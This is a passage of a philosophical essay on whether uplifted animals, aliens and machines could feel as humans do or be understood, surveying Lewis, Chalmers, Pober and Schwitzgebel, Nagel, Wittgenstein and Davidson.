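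Uplifters might also be able to make an octopus more sociable. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a handful of octopuses MDMA, a drug that makes people feel closer to others, and the animals spent more time near another octopus. This suggests that octopuses have some of the chemistry for tolerating company, but it doesn't show that they felt affection.

| Influence | Uplifted chimpanzee | Uplifted octopus |
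|---|---|---|
| Inherited emotion | Attachment, rivalry, concern for rank | Avoidance of harm, exploration, little sign of attachment |
| Upbringing in human culture | Extends a childhood already spent learning from others | Replaces a life with no teachers |
| Designers' choices | Perhaps speech and less aggression | Probably a longer life and more tolerance of company |

Only the first row covers how similar the animal was to humans before anyone intervened. An octopus would need far more from the other two rows than a chimpanzee would before it could join a human society, so if it ended up seeming more human than the chimpanzee, that would be mostly the work of its makers.

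### Likeness that people put there

Designers would disagree about what to make. In Supply Side Liberal's *The Moral Duty of Uplift (in David Brin's Sense)*, the economist Miles Kimball wants to change each species as little as possible while enabling it to write novels, because the novels would help us understand minds unlike our own. But he would also breed or engineer it to be nonviolent towards humans, as people did when they turned wolves into dogs. Dvorsky would ban changes that deliberately restrict an animal's psychology, because he fears that people would create contented slaves. Taking away a chimpanzee's aggression looks like such a restriction, so the two men might produce different chimpanzees. If Kimball's were gentle, that would reflect his design and wouldn't be evidence of what chimpanzees are like.

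Upbringing raises the same difficulty. An octopus that learned to write by reading human novels might fill its own novels with love affairs and unhappy families because it had learned that novels are about such things. It might also have come to care about them. A feeling caused by people can still be real, but it wouldn't show that octopuses had always felt that way.

Researchers could partly separate the effects of alteration and upbringing by raising altered and unaltered siblings, some with people and some with their own kind. If only the human-raised animals resented an unfair share, upbringing would be the likely cause. If the altered animals resented it whoever raised them, and their unaltered siblings never did, the likely cause would be the alteration. Resentment in unaltered animals raised by their own kind would be evidence that the species already had this tendency.

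A colony of uplifted octopuses with no human teachers could also test the case for shared concepts. If they began to count or trade, that would be some evidence that clever animals tend to discover these things. The evidence would be weaker if the designers had made them clever by copying the genes that build a human brain.

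## Whether a mind made of other materials would feel anything like what we feel

An uplifted octopus would still have nerve cells, and some of its signalling chemicals would be closely related to ours. An alien might have neither. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), the philosopher David Lewis imagined a Martian whose mind works by moving fluid around. When something injures the Martian, small cavities in its feet inflate, and it behaves as a person in pain would. Lewis thought the Martian would be in pain.

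### A Martian and a madman

Lewis paired the Martian with a human madman whose brain sometimes goes into the same state as ours does when we are in pain, but without the usual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings the state on, and it helps him concentrate on mathematics. When it is intense, he crosses his legs and snaps his fingers, but he never tries to make it stop. Lewis thought the madman could be in pain too.

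Each case is a problem for a simple theory of pain. According to the identity theory, pain is a particular physical state of the brain. The Martian has no such state, so on this theory it couldn't be in pain however badly it was hurt. According to functionalism, pain is whatever state has the functional role of pain. This implies that the Martian can be in pain, as Lewis wanted, but also that the madman isn't in pain.

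Lewis combined the two theories, as Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the usual causes and effects of pain in members of that population. An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The injured Martian is in pain because its feet are inflated, and that state is pain for Martians. The madman is in pain because he is human and his brain is in the state that plays the role of pain in most humans.

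Lewis used four criteria to decide which population is appropriate: whether it is the human population, whether the individual belongs to it, whether the individual is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward shows that these criteria fail for a mad Martian, whose feet inflate for strange reasons and with strange effects.

| Population | Human | Includes the mad Martian | The mad Martian is typical of it | Natural kind |
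|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Lewis wanted the relevant population to be Martians, but each population meets two criteria. Alward tries weighting the criteria differently, finds that other cases require contradictory weights, and suspects that nobody can save the theory.

Under Lewis's theory, whether someone is in pain also depends on other people. If everyone died except the madman and a few others like him, he would become a typical human, and his state might no longer count as pain even though nothing in him had changed. These problems matter less for aliens than for madmen, because most aliens we met would presumably be typical of their species.

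Some philosophers object that defining pain by its causes and effects leaves out how it feels. Lewis (1983), in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replies that pain is a feeling, so a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of which states feel painful. On this view, if the inflation of a Martian's feet is pain, it hurts. The critics think that a state could have the same causes and effects as pain but feel different, or like nothing.

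### One pain or many

The Martian is an example of multiple realisation, the idea that quite different physical states can realise the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1967 from the variety of animals on Earth. Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain were one physical state, all these animals would have to be in that state exactly when they were in pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely, given how much their nervous systems differ.

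Lewis replied in 1969 that the identity theory needs only a small change, because pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Similarly, "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Physicists already treat temperature as different physical properties in different systems. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, has a temperature.

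Whether a human and an octopus share a state also depends on how much detail we use to describe it. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) describes William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's argument that we usually speak of pain loosely, and that if we described brains just as loosely, human and octopus brains would seem alike too. If we describe the brains in enough detail to tell them apart, we should describe the pains in the same detail, and then their causes and effects will also differ. So even if both animals are in pain, we can't assume it is the same kind of pain.

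### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Tom Cuda in 1985 and David Chalmers in the 1990s used a thought experiment to argue that a mind's material doesn't matter in itself. In Chalmers's version, from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), someone replaces one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replaces another, and continues until only chips are left. Chalmers calls the result Robot. It behaves just as the person would have, because each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced.

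If Robot feels nothing, the person's experience must have disappeared at some point. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on or off, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

The alternative is that experience faded. Chalmers imagines Joe, halfway through the process, watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but sees only a faint pink, and complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

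This argument would show only that Robot feels something. To argue that Robot feels the same as the person, Chalmers supposes that the person sees red where Robot sees blue. If we divide the replacement into ten equal stages, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference, since nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Suppose the person has both versions of that tenth of the brain, the neurons and the chips, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would change the colour the person sees, but the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would get the same signals either way. Chalmers thinks this is absurd. He concludes that two systems with the same functional organisation, described in fine enough detail, have the same experiences whatever their material.

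John Searle thought that as a person's neurons were replaced, they might slowly go blind and want to cry out, but hear their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought would have to occur somewhere in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement.

*Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) makes a better objection. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. The chips are designed to leave everything the person thinks and says unchanged, so the person would report no change whether or not there was one. Chalmers has a reply. The molecules in our brains change all the time, so if a change of material could alter experience without our noticing,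 our own experiences might be shifting unnoticed now.

### What a chip would have to copy

Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block reject an earlier step, the claim that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Pober and Schwitzgebel list some of the details it would have to reproduce. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. Its membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside cells. Blood flow and glial cells also affect what a neuron does, and many changes build up inside it long before they alter its signals.

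Cao argues that a brain's function limits what it can be made of, partly because the chemistry that keeps its cells alive also carries information. For example, cells use the molecule ATP for energy, but neurons also respond to it as a signal. In principle a computer could calculate all these effects, but simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A chip that calculated these effects too slowly wouldn't be doing the neuron's job. Even a brain's colour, which has no function, may be hard to change, because there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. Cao is more optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, since far fewer details would matter.

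None of this refutes Chalmers's principle, which is only about systems with the same organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with a world in which only neurons, glia and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. But if exact copies in other materials are impossible, we can learn very little from the principle about aliens such as Lewis's Martian, which was not a copy of a human brain.

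The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises a more radical possibility that Block also raises. A brain performs computations through biological processes that are not themselves computations, and consciousness may depend on those processes. If so, an alien could perform the same computations as a human and feel nothing. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, Block holds that the only sufficient reason to think a nonhuman is conscious is its likeness to humans at the right level of description, so an alien's clever behaviour wouldn't be enough.

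### A thousand other species

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that we probably can't replace neurons with chips that do the same job. Their own argument doesn't require a copy of a human brain. It has three premises:

1. The observable universe contains, over its lifetime, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of these species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

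They conclude that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates. A species is behaviourally sophisticated if, judging by its behaviour alone, it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.

A thousand species would be about one for every billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a median scientific estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy, so they are assuming only about a billionth of that, which looks very cautious. But nobody has detected any such civilisation, and the estimates depend heavily on how hard it is for one to evolve. Suppose there are a trillion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, every star has one suitable planet, and a technological species appears only after several independent lucky steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If there are five steps, we should expect about a thousand of these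 species, but a sixth would reduce the expected number to 0.1, and we would probably be alone.

The claim about substrates is easier to defend, partly because, for Pober and Schwitzgebel, two substrates need only differ in their basic chemical building blocks to count as substantially different. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids, but the same few elements could form about 10^54 different sets, and a partial search found thousands that do as well as ours in certain respects. In sulphuric acid, found in the clouds of Venus, silicon forms far more stable compounds than it does in water, so life there might use silicon alongside carbon. But Pober and Schwitzgebel cite chemists who consider it "almost certainly impossible" for silicon to replace carbon as the backbone of life's large molecules.

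By this definition, an alien with a few unfamiliar amino acids but otherwise ordinary nerve cells would have a substantially different substrate. If every conscious alien were like that, the conclusion would be true even if Lewis's hydraulic Martian felt nothing. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that differences in chemistry would probably lead to differences in cells and brains. Even on Earth, many mollusc neurons lack the clear division between input and output fibres typical of vertebrate neurons. Their guess is reasonable, but they know of no studies of how a brain with a different chemistry would work.

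The first two premises are also in tension. If technological species are as rare as one per billion galaxies, they may need very special conditions, which could include a chemistry like ours.

### Would we be suspiciously lucky?

Pober and Schwitzgebel extend a principle from astronomy to argue that some of these species are conscious. Without evidence to the contrary, astronomers assume that we aren't at the centre of the universe. Similarly, Pober and Schwitzgebel's Copernican Principle of Consciousness says we should assume that we aren't privileged among behaviourally sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2% of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20% were, we would be less lucky, and 200 species out of a thousand would still be conscious.

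Those 200 might all share our chemistry, but Pober and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely. They expect any division between conscious and nonconscious species to match some important difference in what the species can do, and they see no reason why every species with another chemistry should lack an important ability.

In their joint article on aliens and robots, Schwitzgebel and Pober consider whether the principle proves too much. Our species might be the only one with exactly ten fingers, and we wouldn't find that suspicious. They answer that consciousness, unlike having ten fingers, is special, since many people think it is what makes life valuable. The principle also applies only where we don't already know that the others in the comparison group differ from us. It doesn't apply to the group of all things that contain carbon, where we are certainly privileged because the group includes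 lumps of coal.

Block could say that we do have relevant evidence, since every creature we are confident is conscious has a biological nervous system. But all those creatures are related and come from one planet, so they share many features, and we can't tell which of these consciousness requires.

Perhaps our luck should not surprise us, since only conscious beings can find themselves conscious, however few they are. Suppose that either all thousand species are conscious or only one is. If we treat our species as a random choice from all thousand, our being conscious is certain on the first hypothesis and has a probability of 1/1,000 on the second, which favours the first by a thousand to one. But if we treat it as a random choice from the conscious species, our being conscious is certain on both hypotheses and favours neither.

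Schwitzgebel and Pober compare us with all behaviourally sophisticated species. They rightly point out that a principle restricted to conscious observers would be useless for deciding whether aliens are conscious, but this doesn't show that the restriction is a mistake. Even the comparison they prefer favours "all are conscious" over "a fifth are conscious" by only five to one. To reach a view about any particular alien, they must also assume that consciousness isn't distributed arbitrarily. We should then presume that a sophisticated alien is conscious unless we find a reason to doubt it, such as an inability to learn flexibly or a body of solid wood.

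The argument therefore gives us some reason to think that sophisticated aliens feel something, though it is weaker than the comparison with astronomy suggests. It is most persuasive against someone who thinks consciousness depends on human chemistry but can't explain why.

### Feeling something without feeling as we do

Pober and Schwitzgebel concede that humanlike consciousness plausibly requires humanlike functional organisation, and that their opponents have shown that an exact copy of this organisation is unlikely in another substrate. They claim only that some sort of consciousness is possible there. So if their argument works, it supports the view that aliens feel something, but not that they feel as we do.

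If aliens are conscious, then the more their brains differ from ours, the more flexible consciousness must be. But those differences also make it less likely that an alien's experiences resemble ours.

Schwitzgebel and Pober describe a universe in which other species "merely seem to feel love" and are really as empty as toasters. They mean the description to make us doubt that we are the only conscious species. Readers can easily forget that it doesn't show that conscious aliens would love anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober also consider Geoffrey Lee's suggestion that other species might have some property that isn't quite consciousness but gives their lives just as much value. They could restate the Copernican principle to cover any such property, but we could then infer even less from it about how alien lives feel.

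The principle doesn't establish valence either, since a creature might be conscious of shapes and sounds without anything feeling good or bad to it. Someone could try to extend the principle by claiming that we would be strangely lucky if only our lives could feel good or bad, but that claim would need its own argument.

A state's functional role can help us guess how it feels. If we already think an alien is conscious, and one of its states makes it guard its wounds and avoid whatever caused them, it is reasonable to guess that this state feels bad. Lewis would call the state pain, but it would still be only roughly like ours. If the cavities in the Martian's feet took an hour to inflate, the Martian might never feel anything like a sudden stab, only something that slowly became unbearable. A human could know that the state was bad and want to help, but would be wrong to imagine that it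 felt like stubbing a toe.

### When the signs are copies

Suppose an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets us, and a robot designed to imitate people greets us too. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should presume that the alien is conscious but not presume the same of the robot, even if its behaviour is equally sophisticated. They don't base this on what the two are made of. They agree that if an alien and a robot were identical in everything that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. But we don't know what matters, so we have to rely on the best explanation of what we see.

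Mimicry best explains the robot's greeting, as it did the toy's "hello". Schwitzgebel and Pober compare such cases with viceroy butterflies, which evolved to look like toxic monarch butterflies because birds avoid monarchs. A viceroy may be toxic too, but its wing pattern alone isn't good evidence of that. Likewise, "I'm delighted" is evidence of delight when a person writes it, but not when it comes from a language model that learned to match human text.

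Children also learn by copying, but Schwitzgebel and Pober don't count most of this copying as mimicry. A child who hears an adult name an object and repeats the word does so because they understand what it refers to. A hungry baby doesn't learn to cry by copying anyone.

One reply to the mimicry argument is that a good enough imitation may require the real thing. Schwitzgebel and Pober partly agree, since the obvious way to act for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. But an imitation only has to convince its audience, and people are easily convinced. And even if a system would need a memory to seem to remember, it is much less clear that it would need feelings to talk convincingly about them.

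Another reply is that engineers now train language models to do more than match human text, for instance by rewarding correct answers and successful actions. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models aren't pure mimics, and that the argument would no longer apply to a system trained mainly by dealing with the world directly. If a model earns rewards for solving problems, its solutions are good evidence that it has some real ability. But the human text it learned from, not those rewards, explains why it describes a problem as enjoyable.

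Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Michael Tye, argue that language models have humanlike structures inside them. Such structures are the right kind of evidence to look for, because the mimicry argument discounts only outward signs. They might help to show that a model has something like an emotion, but they would tell us little about aliens, because the model learned from people.

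The mimicry argument also creates a difficulty for the Copernican argument. If machines are behaviourally sophisticated but not conscious, we may be privileged among behaviourally sophisticated things. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest three responses: we could assume that mimics are rare in the universe, exclude them from the comparison, or remain undecided about whether machines are conscious. They think mimics probably are rare, because a civilisation that sent out robotic probes would want them to explore and to repair themselves, rather than to please an audience.

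The two philosophers disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that today's chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that other materials can support consciousness, we need a reason to exclude silicon. So people who accept the whole argument about aliens can still disagree about machines.

An alien could also mimic us in some of its behavior. If it had learned English from our broadcasts and told us that its foot hurt, it might have chosen those words for their effect on us. How it treated an injured foot when no humans were around would be better evidence of pain.

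## Whether another mind could be too different to understand

Even if the alien's foot really did hurt, we might not understand the alien, because understanding a mind is different from resembling it. Two species could have very similar feelings, but if one signalled them by scent and the other by radio, they might never notice the similarity. Conversely, a honey hunter can understand a honeyguide well enough to follow it to a nest without knowing what beeswax tastes like to the bird.

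Some philosophers think we will never understand some parts of other minds, however long we study them. Thomas Nagel argued this about the experience of bats. Donald Davidson argued that we could never have good reason to believe something was a language if we couldn't translate any of it. The two claims don't conflict, because Nagel's is about experience and Davidson's is about language.

### What it is like to be a bat

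Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, starts from the definition that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, yet the main sense of most bats is unlike any of ours. They make very high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge an object's distance, size, shape, motion and texture.

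Nagel wanted to know what being a bat is like for the bat. A person who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day is only imagining how a human would feel behaving like a bat. Nagel allowed that we can form a rough idea of the bat's experience by supposing that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that their sonar lets them perceive what lies ahead in three dimensions. But he thought each of these experiences also has a specific character that we can't conceive.

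Studying the bat's brain wouldn't tell us what its experience is like. Nagel explains why by comparing experience with lightning. A Martian without eyes could learn what lightning is by ignoring how it looks to humans and studying the electrical discharge, which many kinds of creature could investigate. Scientists usually come to understand a thing better by setting aside how it appears to one species. But we can't set aside how things appear to the bat when its experience is what we want to understand.

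Nagel concludes that there are facts that no human language can express. He asks anyone who doubts this to imagine Martians who study us and decide that humans have perception and perhaps appetite, and that there is nothing more specific to know. We know they would be wrong because we know how detailed our own experience is. He argues that we are in the same position as those Martians when we study bats.

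Nagel still thinks one person can know what another is feeling, because he takes a point of view to be a type that many individuals can share. This becomes harder as two creatures become less alike. He argues that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, but he doesn't conclude that it isn't. We can learn what a bat detects and predict what it will do next without knowing how its sonar feels.

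We might not understand alien experience even in outline. Nagel thought it likely that our most general terms for experience wouldn't fit some conscious life elsewhere, though he gave no separate argument for this.

### How much an outsider could learn

Nagel ended by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience that doesn't rely on empathy or imagination. Such a description might make partial sense to a creature that could never have the experience itself. He suggested starting with humans, by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. He thought comparing red to the sound of a trumpet was little use, but that the structure of perception might be easier to convey.

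A blind person, for example, can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, and that the hues form a circle. The language networks that Huh and colleagues studied recovered a similar arrangement from text alone. But this structure doesn't determine how any colour looks. If the hues formed a perfectly even circle, rotating it by a third would preserve every relation between them, so the same description would fit someone who saw blue wherever other people see red. Nagel also expected such a description to leave something out.

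We could describe part of a bat's experience in the same way. A horseshoe bat lowers the pitch of its calls as it flies faster, so the echoes return at the pitch its ears resolve best. A moth's beating wings make the pitch of the echoes waver, while a still leaf doesn't. So we can reasonably guess that a fluttering moth stands out to the bat, much as a flashing light does to us.

Humans may also be able to get closer to the bat's point of view than Nagel's main argument suggests. In a footnote, he mentions that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes. Someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine the bat's more refined sonar. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of two blind men who find their way by clicking. Recordings that contained echoes activated a region that normally processes vision,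 while similar recordings without echoes didn't. This hints that sonar could feel more like seeing than hearing, although brain activity doesn't show what an experience is like.

Nagel accepted that a person who echolocates by clicking could partly conceive of a bat's experience, but he argued that even this requires partly taking up the bat's point of view. That seems possible because humans and bats both have ears and mammalian brains, and both hear sound through air. Nobody has a comparable basis for understanding an alien that finds its way by sensing electric fields.

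### The talking lion

A bat can't tell us about its experience, but even speech might not be enough for us to understand an animal. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, notes that the remark seems absurd at first, and that critics often complain that Wittgenstein knew nothing about animals.

On one common reading, Wittgenstein's remark about the lion is about what gives words their meaning. He asked when an explorer in an unknown country would say that the people there were giving orders. Besides hearing the sounds, the explorer would have to see what led up to them, whether anyone obeyed, and what happened if they refused. Wittgenstein called the shared ways of living behind a language a "form of life". He probably didn't mean that the lion's thoughts would be hidden inside it, since he held that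 other people very often know when someone is in pain.

Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, describes how far some philosophers take this reading. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argue that lions' natural behaviour is too different from ours for any noise they made to count as speech. Hans-Johann Glock thinks that understanding an alien language requires shared patterns of behaviour, which require common needs, emotions and ways of perceiving. He expects we would not know how to understand spherical Martians.

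The obvious objection is that lions and humans already share hunger, threat and rest. If a lion made the same sound whenever it was hungry and then went hunting, we would have a good idea of where to start understanding it. This objection relies on Wittgenstein's own standard, because hunting when hungry is the kind of shared behaviour his explorer uses. Sandis also thinks it would be bizarre if nobody could begin to understand another without already sharing a culture.

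Other things a lion said might be harder to understand. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and a talking lion might have an ordinary, approving word for this. We could translate the word correctly and still find the approval baffling.

Sandis distinguishes understanding someone's words from understanding the person, which gives Wittgenstein's remark a more plausible meaning. Just before it, Wittgenstein described travellers who master the language of a strange country but still don't understand the people. Sandis gives an example from the cartoon *Futurama*, in which two aliens watch the sitcom *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes. One then asks why Ross, the largest friend, doesn't simply eat the other five. We understand the question, but not the way of life in which it would be sensible to ask it.

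People can be just as hard to understand. The Crow chief Plenty Coups said that after the buffalo went away, "nothing happened". The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote a book about this remark and still couldn't say with confidence what Plenty Coups had meant. Wittgenstein pointed out that we might learn to predict a person's reactions and still not understand him.

In a letter to the economist Piero Sraffa, Wittgenstein suggested that people expect to understand one another because they look alike. If some looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, they would expect to understand one another less. By this reasoning, we might be more likely to overestimate how well we understand an uplifted chimpanzee than an uplifted octopus, because the chimpanzee looks more like us.

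### Interpreting an unknown speaker

Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we need to know a good deal about a speaker's beliefs to know what the speaker means, but we mostly find out what people believe from what they say. He gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position.) The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the friend had a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

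The same problem arises for every sentence in an unknown language. Suppose an explorer asks a speaker about the sentence "Sul dara" on 20 occasions when both are indoors.

| Occasions | What is happening outside | Speaker's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | It is raining | Accepts the sentence |
| 7 | It is dry | Rejects it |
| 1 | It is dry, but someone out of sight is spraying the window with a hose | Accepts it |

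If the sentence means "It is raining", the speaker was right 19 times and made one understandable mistake. If it means "Water is falling outside", the speaker was right every time. If it means "It is not raining", the speaker was right once and wrong 19 times about weather in plain view.

The last interpretation fits the record if the speaker's beliefs are strange enough. The explorer rejects it by assuming that the speaker is usually right about obvious things, which is the principle of charity. To choose between the other two, the explorer can point out the hose. If the speaker then takes back "Sul dara", the phrase probably means "It is raining". Charity therefore doesn't always favour the interpretation on which the speaker makes the fewest mistakes, since some mistakes are easy to explain.

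Davidson thought that an interpreter can't do without charity. If a speaker could believe anything, any sentence could mean anything, and interpretation could never start. Even disagreement depends on charity, because the explorer has to work out what most of the speaker's sentences mean before she can say that the speaker is wrong about the rain.

The method can work even if the two sides have different senses. If the speaker were like Freitas's animal, "Sul dara" might go with a fall in humidity that the explorer couldn't feel, but an instrument could reveal the pattern. A radio message is harder to interpret because we can't watch the senders' surroundings, so it makes sense to begin with arithmetic, as Freudenthal did in Lincos. Suppose a message contains the line "2 A 2 B 4". If B means "equals", A could mean either "plus" or "times". A second line, "2 A 3 B 5", rules out "times", but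 only if we assume that the senders can do simple sums.

### Why a wholly alien language might make no sense

Philosophers use "conceptual scheme" for a system of concepts that organises experience. Many have supposed that another creature's scheme could be so foreign that we couldn't express any of its thoughts. Davidson linked schemes to languages, so speakers share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. If a scheme were wholly alien, we couldn't translate any significant part of its speakers' language.

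Davidson argued that we could never discover that a speaker's concepts were radically different from ours. To treat a creature's noises as speech, we must suppose that it has fairly detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can't work out what these are without interpreting the noises. Interpretation requires charity, the assumption that the creature's beliefs are mostly true by our standards. If we succeed, we will therefore have found that it agrees with us about a great many things. If we fail completely, we have no good reason to think that the noises are speech.

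One might instead define a language as anything that organises the world or fits the evidence. Davidson replied that only things with parts can be organised. Organising a closet, for example, means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. If an alien language sorts things that we can also pick out, we already share some concepts with its speakers.

Davidson argued that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply true, so a wholly alien language would be one whose sentences were largely true but untranslatable. He denied that we understand truth apart from translation, and relied on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and must imply a similar statement for every other German sentence. Each of these statements contains an English translation of the German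 sentence, so we couldn't state such a theory for a language we couldn't translate.

Partial differences are easier to understand. Suppose an uplifted octopus says "I didn't move" after one of its arms acts on its own and reaches for a crab. The octopus may disagree with us about what happened, or it may mean something different by "I". Davidson thought no evidence could force us to choose between such explanations. But we can describe the puzzle only because we and the octopus agree about arms, crabs and which arm moved.

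### Impossible, or only impossible to detect?

Davidson also rejected the conclusion that all minds are basically alike. He argued that if we can't make sense of the claim that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of the claim that everyone shares one either. His argument covers only speakers, so it doesn't apply to bats, which have no sentences to translate.

The argument therefore shows at most that any creature we could recognise as a speaker must agree with us about many things. That could be true even if the universe were full of speakers we couldn't recognise. SETI has a similar limit, since it can find only beings whose traces look artificial to us. Davidson needs the link between truth and translation to rule out unrecognisable speakers. But Tarski's test is about what we can state in our own language. If we couldn't state when an alien's sentences were true, it wouldn't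 obviously follow that none of them were true.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel accused Davidson of idealism. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes the view Nagel was attacking as the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Nagel thought this makes reality depend too much on minds like ours. Against it, he compared us with people whose mental age is permanently nine. Some truths would be beyond them, and any of them who concluded that no such truths existed would be mistaken. Similarly, other beings might understand things that we can't.

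Edward finds Nagel's case unconvincing and doubts that Davidson is the kind of idealist Nagel describes. One reason is that Davidson's claim is about languages, whereas *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the idealist claim as one about anything that exists. Even if we could translate every language, the universe might still contain things that no speaker could ever conceive.

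The comparison with a nine-year-old listening to adults discuss quantum mechanics is still a good reason to think that some minds might have concepts we could never acquire. It doesn't support the idea of a wholly alien language, because the child can follow the adults when they talk about dinner or the dog, and so knows they are still speaking when they move on to quantum mechanics.

Davidson considered how there might be a language we couldn't translate. We might translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating. But suppose our translations of Saturnian have worked for years, and some Saturnians return from Pluto able to build a new engine, which they say the Plutonians explained in terms that English lacks. If the engine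 works, we have some evidence that Plutonian is a language, even though we can't translate the explanation.

Davidson could fairly reply that anyone who can explain an engine must have beliefs about its parts, and we could describe some of those beliefs. The example still suggests that we can recognise a language before we can interpret it, even if the mind it describes isn't wholly alien. Scholars recognised Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece, as writing about fifty years before Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

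McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, objects that merely referring to an alien's concepts gives us no conception of them. This is right, but we can have evidence that something exists without understanding it. Nagel imagines someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a safe, and opens it weeks later to find a butterfly. That person has reason to believe the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how this could have happened.

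Nagel's argument about the bat could be sound even if Davidson was right about language. If a talking bat made a certain sound whenever a moth was two metres ahead, we could translate the sound as "There is a moth two metres ahead" and even argue with the bat about the distance. But we still wouldn't know what the echo was like for the bat.

In *Is Nagel Davidsonible?*, Borgoni and Pedroso use Davidson against Nagel's picture of a single world that different creatures approach from different points of view. They explain that, for Davidson, this picture relies on the division between scheme and content that he rejected. But Nagel's bat argument seems to depend only on the assumption that the bat's experience has some definite character, which would be one more fact about the world.

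### How alien are the philosophers' aliens?

Philosophers who discuss interpreting unknown speakers typically expect "familiar contents in alien garb", as Cappelen and Dever put it in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). Davidson's argument encourages this expectation because his interpreter looks for a speaker who already has a lot in common with us, one who has beliefs, notices much the same events as we do, and accepts sentences because they seem true.

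Cappelen and Dever describe how interpretation could fail if we saw that a creature was sorting things intelligently but had no category that matched its own. They imagine a computer system that investigates why people in a community are dying younger. It traces the problem to a single factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. We could see which things the system had grouped together without knowing what they had in common.

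Their second case is more serious. Davidson's style of interpretation requires beliefs and desires, or at least rational action, and an alien might have none of these. The principle of charity would then not help, because the alien would have no beliefs for an interpreter to treat as mostly true.

Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful about the first problem. We might find a concept of our own that overlaps with the alien one, much as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting represents. Or we might learn the new concept by joining in its use. Inventing a word wouldn't be enough. If we defined "gloobish" as whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes, we would have a label but still not know what the system had found.

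They also think there is a limit to how alien a meaningful system could be. Suppose someone claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks express meanings through the position of their quartz crystals. We would want to know how the crystals could make the rock's "message" about snow rather than anything else. Likewise, anyone who claims that an uninterpretable alien is thinking or speaking should be able to explain what makes its states meaningful. This keeps part of Davidson's point without requiring that we can translate the alien.

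On this approach, how well we could understand a creature depends on which features it shares with us. Cappelen and Dever are reasonably optimistic about talking lions, and think our pets are even more like us. They put the ocean in Lem's *Solaris* near the other extreme. It has no obvious goals or states that keep track of the world.

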